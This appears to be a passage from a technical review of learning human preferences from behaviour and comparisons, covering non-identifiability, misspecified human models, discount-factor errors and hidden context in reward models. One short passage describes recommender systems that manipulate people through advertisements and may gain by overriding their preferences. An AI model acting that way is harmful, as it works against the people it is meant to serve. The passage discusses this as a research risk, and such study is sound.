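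Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this without proving it. A reasonable account of a person has to include facts about their biases that aren't labelled as biases in the policy. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An adequate planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments about what is rational differ between cultures and can change in one person after an argument. If all this added even 100 bits, the same prior would favour a degenerate pair by about 10^30 to 1. They also consider penalties for long running times, but these don't remove the problem.

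One could fairly reply that nobody would believe the last four rows of the table, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond both simplicity and what they have observed. But smaller reversals are not absurd. People do disagree about whether Bob smokes because he values it or in spite of what he values, which is the same ambiguity confined to one part of his life.

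### Where the confidence comes from

Bayes' rule shows what this does to a learner's confidence. For two explanations, h₁ and h₂,

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If both hypotheses give every possible record of behaviour the same probability, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so the odds never change from their prior value, as in the habit example.

This can be hard to notice, because the learner's belief about the reward may still change. Suppose the learner thinks the driver is equally likely to want a quick or a slow journey home. It also assumes a 99% chance that the driver takes the road they expect to suit them best, and a 1% chance that they take the one they expect to suit them least. It then sees the driver take the main road on a Monday. Either the driver wants a quick journey and took the road they expected to suit them best, or they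 want a slow one and took the road they expected to suit them least. The learner is now 99% sure that the driver wants a quick journey.

It may look as if one drive had taught the learner what the driver wants. In fact, the drive only showed that the driver wants speed if they choose sensibly and slowness if they don't. The 99% is the figure that the designer typed in for choosing sensibly. After a thousand more drives it will still be 99%, and had the designer typed in 90%, it would be 90%. Armstrong and Mindermann express the dependence in a formula:

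P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is a sum over the planners p. Without a prior over planners, that probability is undefined and Bayes' rule cannot be applied.

The learner that reached 4,096 to 1 after ten choices in the earlier example had ruled out backwards choosers from the start. If it had given them a 1% chance, it would have reached only about 97 to 1, and no number of further choices could have taken it past 99 to 1. A learner's confidence about a preference can grow without limit only if it gave zero probability to other explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Ruling those out is sometimes sensible, but it is the designer's decision. A limit of 99 to 1 would be well calibrated if one person in a hundred chose backwards, but the designer could not check that fraction from any record of what people do.

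Manipulation makes this a practical problem. Armstrong and Mindermann mention machine learning systems that show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. The advertisement may have changed what buyers want, so that they chose rationally, or it may have overridden wants that stayed the same. Both explanations predict the same sales, so a system that places the advertisements can't learn from sales alone whether it has served its customers or worked against them. It may also have a reason to favour the first explanation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, even a system that gives the altered preference a small probability can gain by overriding people if that preference is easy enough to satisfy.

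### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

So far, the person and the learner have agreed on what there is to want, such as a short drive or a punctual bus. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this can't be taken for granted either. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their own models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. They want the things themselves, not just the impression of them. Someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years is living happily wants that to be true, even if they will never find out.

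The essay imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person usually doesn't notice and ranks these worlds the same as the others, but ranks them low when the pictures include a news report of mass graves. The AI may learn that the person objects to genocides appearing in the news. If the AI instead asks the person to rank its possible actions, the person can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their understanding of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

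Wentworth then shows that behaviour would leave values open even if the person were a perfect reasoner with no biases. Suppose someone's utility has two parts:

u = f(things their choices affect) + w × g(the happiness of strangers they will never affect)

The second part is the same whatever the person does, so it cancels out when options are compared. A weight w of 5, 0 or −5 leads to identical choices. This ambiguity is harmless while the AI only helps with the person's own decisions. As with the unreliable bus, it starts to matter when the situation changes, because an AI that can affect those strangers needs to know w. Watching the person in more situations can resolve the ambiguity only if the person can affect the strangers in some of them.

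A harder case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts don't exist, it is unclear how an AI should satisfy this value, or what it would mean to estimate it correctly. Steinhardt's warning was about errors in the learner's model. Wentworth thinks the problem is more severe, because the inputs to a person's values are defined in the person's own model, which designers can't choose. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict the world badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

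Wentworth accepts, however, that some concepts carry over between different pictures of the world. A tree is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Much of what people want from an assistant probably involves such patterns, but it is difficult to tell which concepts carry over and which do not. If a concept matches nothing in the world, there is no true value for the learner's interval to contain, as with incomplete preferences.

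### Doubt that there is a utility function

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) takes the objection further. The methods it criticises include assistance games, in which a machine treats a person's utility function as unknown and tries to help them while learning about it. Spizzirri grants that this handles uncertainty better than other methods do, but argues that the framework can only express uncertainty about which utility function someone has, not about whether they have one.

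The learner's hypotheses do not include "this person has no utility function", so the probability of that starts at zero and stays there. Even a completely flat posterior, which represents ignorance about which hypothesis is correct, assigns probability one to the claim that one of them is.

To show that the missing possibility is plausible, Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, some preferences are incomplete, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold, and the utility function the learner is estimating doesn't exist. Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem, because the system must still select one option when it acts, and doing so requires a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision.

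The logical point holds whether or not Berlin is right. Spizzirri goes further and treats Berlin's critique as showing that the utility assumption is false, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from a philosophical position that many people dispute. A designer can also partly close the logical gap by adding hypotheses in which a person's preferences are incomplete and giving them some probability. Behaviour might provide some evidence about these hypotheses. If someone is exactly indifferent between two jobs, a small pay rise in one should settle the choice, whereas someone who can't compare the jobs may remain torn. But a learner could also attribute the continued wavering to noisy choices between nearly equal options, so the probability it gave to incomplete preferences would again depend partly on its prior.

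### Assumptions that could close the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. Examples would be that people mostly say what they mean, or that they rarely work against their own interests. They don't list the assumptions a learner would need, but they hope that a few, together with enough data, would allow it to infer the rest.

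The paper's appendix explores one possible source of the missing information, the process inside a person's head. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which one she has, since a program that wanted the money would call when its estimate of winning was above 50%, and one that wanted to lose would call when it was below. But someone reading the code would have to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that. If Alice were human, an observer would first have to work out what the corresponding activity in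 her brain represents.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because a reversed planner can be just as consistent, so they tested two additions. In the first, the learner knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks, uses those to learn how the demonstrator plans, and then infers the rewards in the rest. The second assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains a neural network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

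Shah and colleagues tested both methods on small simulated mazes with twelve artificial demonstrators. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks. Half of the demonstrators also chose noisily. To score a method, the researchers planned with the rewards it had inferred and measured the true reward the plan earned, as a share of the maximum. The method given some of the rewards averaged 90%, and the one that started from a near-optimal planner averaged 86%. The same kind of network earned 80% when it assumed Boltzmann choices throughout and 67% when it assumed perfect ones.

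The neural network itself lowered performance. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning calculation earned 98%, while the two learning methods earned between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner is much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their full results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact calculation beat both methods for all six demonstrators without noise, including the biased ones, but it earned less than 10% for two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged 72% overall.

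One version left out the near-optimal starting point. It fitted the planner and the rewards together with nothing to favour sensible planners, which is close to the situation in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In mazes with the walls moved, this version predicted the actions of all twelve demonstrators better than any other method did. For the perfect demonstrator it was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the version with the starting point. Yet the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. That score was the same for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator's behaviour the method was fitted to. Choosing the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have meant choosing one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

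Each of the successful methods depends on something that can't be checked from within the method. Starting from a near-optimal planner assumes that people are roughly good at getting what they want, which is in doubt with Bob. Using tasks with known rewards relies on whoever says what those rewards are. An experimenter can pay people for points in a game, but some players will also care about finishing early or looking clever. This method also assumes that people plan in the same way in tasks where their rewards are unknown. Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Their only tests used demonstrators that they had programmed to satisfy it. Their simulations also avoided the pointers problem, because every reward belonged to a square on a map that the learner also had.

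## How much error in inferred preferences a modelling mistake causes

No designer will have a perfect model of people, so it matters how wrong the inferred preferences become when the model is only slightly wrong. Some modelling mistakes are harmless, while others cause errors far out of proportion to their size. A realistic example is a mistake about how steeply people discount future rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the many published estimates of this rate cover a fairly large range, so a designer who has to pick one figure will probably pick a wrong one.

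### A wrong discount factor

Suppose a person can have a reward of 10 now or a prize in three steps' time, and takes the 10. The prize is worth 15 to them, but their discount factor is 0.8, so three steps away it counts for only 15 × 0.8³, or 7.7. The learner assumes that the person has a discount factor of 0.9 and always takes the better option. It infers that the prize times 0.9³ is less than 10, so the prize must be worth less than 13.7, which rules out the true value. With the right discount factor, it would have allowed any value up to 19.5.

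If the person faces the choice repeatedly and sometimes errs, the learner can estimate the prize's value instead of only bounding it. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, and the learner knows this. The person takes the 10 about 91% of the time. The learner looks for the value that would produce this rate at a discount factor of 0.9, and with enough data it settles on 15 × (0.8/0.9)³, or about 10.5. After 100 choices, its 95% interval runs from about 9.6 to 11.5. The estimate is 30% too low, and the learner can't detect the error from the interval.

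The error grows with the delay, because each extra step multiplies the estimate by another 0.8/0.9. With unlimited data, the learner would infer a value of 4.6 for the same prize if it were ten steps away. A smaller modelling mistake causes less error when the delay is short. If the person's real discount factor were 0.89, the learner would infer a value of 14.5 for the prize at three steps, but 8.6 at 50 steps.

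None of this leads to bad advice as long as nothing changes. An assistant that keeps using 0.9 makes two mistakes that cancel out, since 10.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 counts for the same 7.7, and it recommends the 10 just as the person would. But if someone then offers the person either 12 now or the prize now, the assistant recommends the 12 and the person loses 3. Correcting only the discount factor can also do harm. If a designer learns that the person's discount factor is 0.8 and updates the assistant without redoing the inference, the three-step prize counts for only 5.4, and the assistant would recommend 6 now over a prize that the person values at 7.7.

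### What each human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly when a human model survives being wrong. Call the learner's model f and the way people really behave g. Each turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function that explains the observed policy under f. The model f is robust to g if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

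f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ is equivalent to R₂

Here R₂ is what the person wants and R₁ is what the learner infers. The definition also requires that f would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct, that f and g differ, and that f can explain any policy that g produces. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

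Skalse and Abate apply both standards to the three models that researchers use most: perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, and maximal causal entropy. Maximal causal entropy assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied.

| What the learner assumes | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
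| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people can take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong noise level (β) |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong weight on variety, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |
| Any of the three, with a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The perfect-choice model is fragile because it treats every action a person takes as best, so someone who occasionally takes the second-best action appears to value it as much as the best one. The Boltzmann model tolerates some error, since the action frequencies can be quite wrong without changing which action is most frequent.

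A learner using the Boltzmann model will therefore find the best action in each situation as long as the person takes it more often than any other action. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The person with the habit in the earlier example doesn't meet this condition, because they picked the worse option 60% of the time. Neither does Alice, who on most days did the opposite of what would have served her best.

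Inferring the whole order of preferences correctly is harder. Suppose a person makes one decision each morning, where the better option is worth 1 more than the other, and one each evening, where it is worth 3 more. They are alert in the morning, with a β of 2, and tired in the evening, with a β of 0.5. A learner that assumes a β of 1 both times will infer a difference of 2 in the morning and 1.5 in the evening. It identifies the better option in each decision but wrongly concludes that the morning decision matters more. If it can help with only one, it will choose the morning decision, which matters a third as much. A wrong β is certain to preserve the order only if it is wrong by the same factor in every situation.

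Even then, the guarantee covers the order but not the learner's confidence. The theorems describe what happens with unlimited data, but the learner that mistook a 70% chooser for an 80% one saw only ten choices and was far too confident.

A wrong discount factor and wrong dynamics, meaning a wrong account of what people expect to follow from their actions, both fall outside both standards. For example, suppose a person can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble on a prize worth 2. They believe they have a 90% chance of winning, so they value the gamble at 1.8. The real chance is 70%, and the learner assumes they know this. To explain how often they gamble, it has to infer that the prize is worth about 2.6 to them. If the chance of winning later drops to 45% and everyone knows it, the learner will still recommend the gamble, though it is now worth only 0.9 to the person.

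Skalse and Abate find the result for discount factors surprising, because researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The result applies to almost any model in which people discount at a constant rate per step, so replacing the Boltzmann rule with a more realistic one wouldn't avoid it. There are exceptions. For example, the result doesn't apply when the learner already knows that the person cares about just one event, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best.

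### When a nearly correct model is not enough

Both standards are all-or-nothing. A learner that confuses a person's 50th and 51st choices fails the stronger one as completely as a learner that reverses the whole ranking. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but they left the question for later work. In their 2024 paper, they addressed it using a measure of distance between reward functions and found no such guarantee.

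To compare two reward functions, the measure first removes differences that don't affect how they rank policies and rescales both functions to the same length. It then takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if their rankings are exactly opposite.

If a person values three meals at 3, 2 and 1, and a learner infers values of 2, 3 and 1, the distance between the two is exactly 0.5. By Skalse and Abate's formula, that distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart. They describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions, which overstates the error. An error of 0.5 is serious, but it leaves the learner with some information about what the person wants.

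Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics, however close to the right ones, can't be sure that the error in its inferred preferences is below 0.5. The only condition on the task is that the person's actions affect what happens next, and only the discount factor result needs it.

This happens because moving reward between moments is harmless only while the discount factor stays the same, as Skalse and Abate showed. Suppose a course of study costs a person 799 in effort now and brings them 1,000 in the next step. At their discount factor of 0.8, the course is worth 1 more than doing nothing, so they slightly favour it. A learner that assumes 0.81 and knows about the 1,000 will infer a cost of 809. That is just over 1% too high, but with that cost, the course is worth −9 at the person's actual discount factor. Because the cost and the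 discounted benefit nearly cancel, a small mistake about discounting is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

This also suggests that the theorem should worry a designer when large amounts can cancel. The three-step example had none, and its error was roughly proportional to the mistake. Skalse and Abate say that it might be possible to avoid their negative results by excluding the reward functions that cause the trouble, as long as the true reward function isn't excluded too. Their definition of robustness is a worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions violates it. They also show how to make it less strict. If a person's true reward is 95% likely to belong to some set of simple reward functions, the learner chooses from that set, and the model is robust within it, then the inferred reward will be close to the true one with a probability of at least 95%.

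Skalse and Abate's result on small changes in behaviour is broader still. It covers any model in which a small change in the reward produces only a small change in the policy, such as the Boltzmann model. If people's real behaviour can differ even slightly from the model's predictions, there is no limit below 1 on the possible error, so the learner may infer the opposite preference order.

This could easily happen with someone who is almost indifferent between two options. With a β of 1, a person who values A at 0.004 more than B picks A 50.1% of the time. If a quirk the model leaves out reduces this to 49.9%, the learner concludes that they prefer B. The distance is 1, but the person loses only 0.004 each time the learner gets it wrong. The measure greatly exaggerates the harm in a case like this because it doesn't account for how much the person cares.

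But one cannot always dismiss the result on these grounds. Someone who values A 4 units more than B would also choose A 50.1% of the time if their choices were extremely noisy (β = 0.001). Choices alone don't distinguish weak preferences from noisy choosing, so they can't show whether the learner's mistake loses 0.004 or 4 units of value.

### A bound on the error, and what it assumes

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a worst case. They measure the mistake in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what people do and what the model predicts, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared difference between its parameters and the true ones. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observed actions, they construct a person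 whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum possible.

In the paper's example, a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1. Someone with a parameter θ near 0 likes low settings, and someone with a θ near 1 likes high ones. The learner sees a single choice, right at the top of the scale, and infers a θ of about 1. The person's θ is actually close to 0, but people like this are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny band at the top. If the band is a trillionth wide, they choose a setting in it less than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence from the model is only about 0.01.

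Hong and colleagues tried to exclude atypical data by requiring every observed action to be the one the person is most drawn to. But on a continuous scale, the person may almost never pick the most attractive point. They acknowledge that their construction is adversarial, because it places the person's quirk at exactly the actions the learner observes, and they think it is unlikely to arise in practice.

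Their positive result replaces this invented person with two assumptions. The first is that exactly one reward function fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which concerns how the probability of an action changes with the reward parameter. Its logarithm must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. Under these assumptions,

average of (θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

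where θ̂ is the inferred parameter and θ* is the true one. The first average is over data sets that the person might produce, and the second is over the situations they actually encounter. If the model improves, the limit on the error falls with it. It falls slowly, however. The bound applies to the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the error that the bound allows.

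Roughly, log-concavity means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that this plausible assumption fails in a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner that sees someone go up has two separate ranges to choose from, and a slight error in its model of the person could make it choose the wrong one.

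The habit example shows that this bound can hold even when the learner infers a reversed preference. The person values B 0.1 more than A but picks A 60% of the time, so the learner infers that A is worth 0.41 more, an error of 0.51. Given the true preference, the model would have predicted A 47.5% of the time, which is a divergence of 0.031. If the habit acts as a constant pull towards A, and the learner knows that the two options differ by at most 0.5, the bound allows an error of up to about 0.57, which is fairly tight. But the error on Skalse and Abate's measure is 1, because reversing a preference between two options completely reverses their order.

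Skalse and Abate make this criticism themselves. Two reward functions can have almost the same parameters but opposite orders, or very different parameters but the same order. They also object that a unique best-fitting reward function rarely exists in real problems, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity should usually hold. These objections seem fair, but the bound describes average data, while Skalse and Abate's guarantees fail if a single pair of reward functions is bad enough. The bound is probably more relevant to a designer whose learner has to estimate a few numbers of known meaning.

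It is less useful as a way to calculate how large an error might be, because the divergence compares people with what the model predicts *for their true reward*. Nobody can compute that without already knowing what they want. What a designer can observe is how well the model fits at the inferred reward, and in the habit example that fit was perfect. Hong and colleagues do derive limits on the divergence from the size of a bias. For a wrong discount factor the limit is

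2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) / ((1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. In the three-step example this comes to 300, while the actual divergence is about 0.9. The formula correctly ties a smaller bias to a smaller limit, but the limit is far too loose to act on.

The bound also applies to the single best-fitting reward, not to a posterior. On Bayesian inference in general, Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi and colleagues, who found that two similar models led to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk, who found that inference was stable under a different measure of similarity.

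### Experiments with simulated and real mistakes

Hong and colleagues then tested how large the errors are for biases that people plausibly have. Their first tests used three maps, each an 8-by-4 grid. A goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and lava was worth nothing and trapped anyone who entered it. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. It assumed that the demonstrator was noisily optimal and understood the map.

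The simulated demonstrators had one of two biases. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, so they took dangerous routes to the goal when the waypoint was safer. Others had a discount factor below the correct 0.98 and tended to settle for the waypoint. As the researchers strengthened either bias, the error in the inferred value rose, but less than proportionally to the divergence in behaviour. As demonstrators misjudged the chance of slipping more severely, both the error and the divergence rose much faster on one map than on the other two. How much a false belief changes a person's behaviour therefore predicts the error better than how false the belief is.

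The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the position of the pad, and the learner assumed a nearly optimal player. One kind of simulated player misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways. For another, the researchers stopped training early to simulate a player still learning the game. They drew ten data sets of 10,000 observations for each condition and again found that small divergences produced small errors.

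Finally, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people. The players tended not to account properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that assumed near-perfect play would infer that they were aiming for the spot where they crashed. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that blended this policy with near-perfect play. The error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps as the model included more of the human policy.

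This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from favourable conditions. Each task had only one unknown number, so the learner could not shift reward between moments the way it did in the course-of-study example. The blended models also moved straight towards the correct answer, whereas researchers who improve a human model in practice may fix one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it, as happened when the designer corrected only the discount factor.

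If a learner knows a person's bias, it may even learn more about their preferences than it would from a perfectly rational person. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan that showed this. For example, suppose someone passes up a reward of 1 to reach a goal three steps away. If they are patient, with a discount factor of 0.98, the learner can infer only that the goal is worth more than 1.06, whereas if they are short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.8, it can infer that the goal is worth more than 1.95. But if the short-sighted person takes the reward of 1 instead and the learner assumes they are patient, it will conclude that the goal is worth less than 1.06, when it could be worth as much as 1.95.

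### Options the person never had

The learner also needs to know which options the person was choosing among. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied what happens when it gets these wrong and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that the effects can be catastrophic.

A worker buys a sandwich every day from a canteen that the learner wrongly believes also sells soup. The worker would actually value soup at 2 more than a sandwich. With a β of 1, after 20 days the learner can rule out any advantage for the sandwich smaller than 1.8, because a smaller one would produce 20 straight sandwich purchases less than 5% of the time. After 200 days, it can rule out any advantage smaller than 4.2. The error keeps growing with more data, limited only by the prior, whereas the learner with the wrong discount factor settled on a fixed value. The result would be the same if the canteen did sell soup but the worker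 didn't know.

The opposite mistake, leaving out an option the person had, can cause almost no error. Suppose the canteen sells sandwiches, soup and a salad that is missing from the learner's model. If the worker follows the Boltzmann rule and the learner ignores the days when they bought salad, the ratio of sandwiches to soups is the same as if the salad didn't exist. The learner finds out nothing about salad, but its conclusions about the other two are sound. So when a designer is unsure whether an option was open to someone, it seems safer to leave it out.

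### People who are still learning

The half-trained players in Lunar Lander knew what they wanted but lacked the skill to get it. People may also be unsure what they like, in which case their early choices are partly experiments. If someone alternates between two restaurants to find out which they prefer, a learner that assumes they already know will infer that they like both about equally. This error is mild if the person later settles on their real favourite, because the later choices eventually outnumber the early ones.

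The error is much larger if the person stops experimenting too soon. Suppose they would like restaurant B better on the whole, but had one bad meal there and never went back. After 99 visits to A and one to B, a learner with a β of 1 estimates that A is worth 4.6 more to them than B. More data of this kind increases the estimate. If asked, the person would probably also say they prefer A, since they don't know they would like B better.

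### When the error outgrows the stated uncertainty

Even an error that does a person very little harm can leave a learner badly calibrated once its intervals have narrowed around the wrong value, as they did in the habit example. This happens sooner when the modelling mistake is larger. Suppose people choose A 5 percentage points more often than the model would predict from their true preference, at rates near 50%. With 20 choices, the learner's 95% interval for the choice rate extends about 22 points either way, so the mistake hardly matters. With 400 choices, it extends about 5 points, the same as the mistake, and contains the right value only about half the time. With 1,600 choices, it contains the right value about 2% of the time.

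An error of size b in the predicted rate, written as a fraction, generally cuts coverage to about half after 1/b² choices. For an error of 1 percentage point, that is 10,000 choices. An assistant that learns from one person over a few weeks may never collect enough data for such a small error to reduce coverage noticeably, but a company that fits one model to millions of pooled choices will pass 10,000 almost immediately.

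## Human comparisons that leave out context or facts

Companies that train language models collect most of their preference data by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They pool the choices and fit a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner usually has no information about who the raters are or what they were looking for, and the raters often can't see everything the AI did. Either gap can leave the learner confidently wrong about what people want, even if every rater chooses carefully.

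### A majority that cares only a little

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 point, while the other 40% prefer B by 10 points. Raters always pick the answer they prefer. If each rater's less preferred answer counts as 0, B is worth 4 points on average and A is worth 0.6. B is therefore the better choice if everyone has to get the same answer. But raters pick A in 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher.

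With 10,000 comparisons, each from a different rater, the fitted log-odds in favour of A are 0.41 with a standard error of 0.02. The 95% interval, about 0.37 to 0.45, is narrow and on the wrong side of zero. As in the habit example, the model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Here, though, the error comes from pooling raters whose preferences differ in strength, not from anyone acting against their own preference.

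The learner would do better if the raters made mistakes. If they followed the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, A's supporters would pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters would almost never pick it. A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model would correctly put B first. The mistakes help because a Boltzmann rater's error rate depends on how much they care. Once β rises above about 1.6, A's supporters make too few mistakes, and the reward model puts A first again.

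### What the pooled scores measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were following or random lapses. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a small inconvenience, but some students may never find out how they could afford college.

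Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is also a voting rule from the 18th century:

Borda(a) = average of P(a beats b) over the possible answers b

They show that this is the same as finding an answer's percentile among all the answers for each rater, then averaging those percentiles across raters. The strength of a rater's preference therefore counts only as far as it changes an answer's percentile.

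This makes the ranking of A and B depend on what else the raters compared. Suppose the data also include an answer C, which A's supporters like least and B's supporters place between B and A. B beats C every time, while A beats B and C 60% of the time each. B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%, so the reward model ranks B above A, even though no rater's preference between them has changed. A's supporters could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

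Standard training recovers the order of average utilities if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer. But in general, no method can guarantee recovering this order from comparisons when raters never err. Asking for numerical scores would help, because a model fitted to them by least squares converges on the average score. It would score B at 4 and A at 0.6, which are the correct average utilities if a point means the same to every rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so average utility is not automatically the right target.

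### Learning a spread instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of values instead of one score. In one version, each answer has a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A second, "categorical" version gives a probability to each of a fixed list of possible values. Both versions look for the distributions that make the observed choices most likely. The spread represents the effect of hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it doesn't shrink to nothing as comparisons accumulate.

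They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They left out which question the raters had answered. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. They also measured how often the models agreed with people about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

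| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, judged by its mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, judged by its mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
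| Categorical, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by a value near the bottom of its range of scores, which penalizes answers that score well on one question and badly on the other. Learning a distribution did not reduce the problem by itself. When answers were judged by their mean scores, both new models ranked the harmful answer first more often than the standard model did.

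The spreads also showed that the combined data mixed two questions. In the bell-curve model, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value after training on helpfulness alone and 77% after training on harmlessness alone, but only 53% after training on the combined data. The categorical model's figures were 63%, 53% and 41%. A drop like this can indicate mixed data, but the percentages depend heavily on which model is used. A wide spread also doesn't show whether raters disagreed or chose erratically, because the method treats both as hidden context.

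The method also doesn't solve the 60/40 problem. With only A and B to compare, the bell-curve version must give A the higher mean, because A wins more than half the time. The categorical version can represent the raters' true values, but it calculates win rates as if different raters had valued the two answers. Given the true values, it would predict that A wins 48% of comparisons, not 60%, so fitting it to the comparisons would rule out those values.

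### How far comparisons can depart from average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility is lost when raters do make mistakes, following the Boltzmann rule with the same β. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half of what was possible. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

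(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 for a β of 5, and close to β/2 for larger values.

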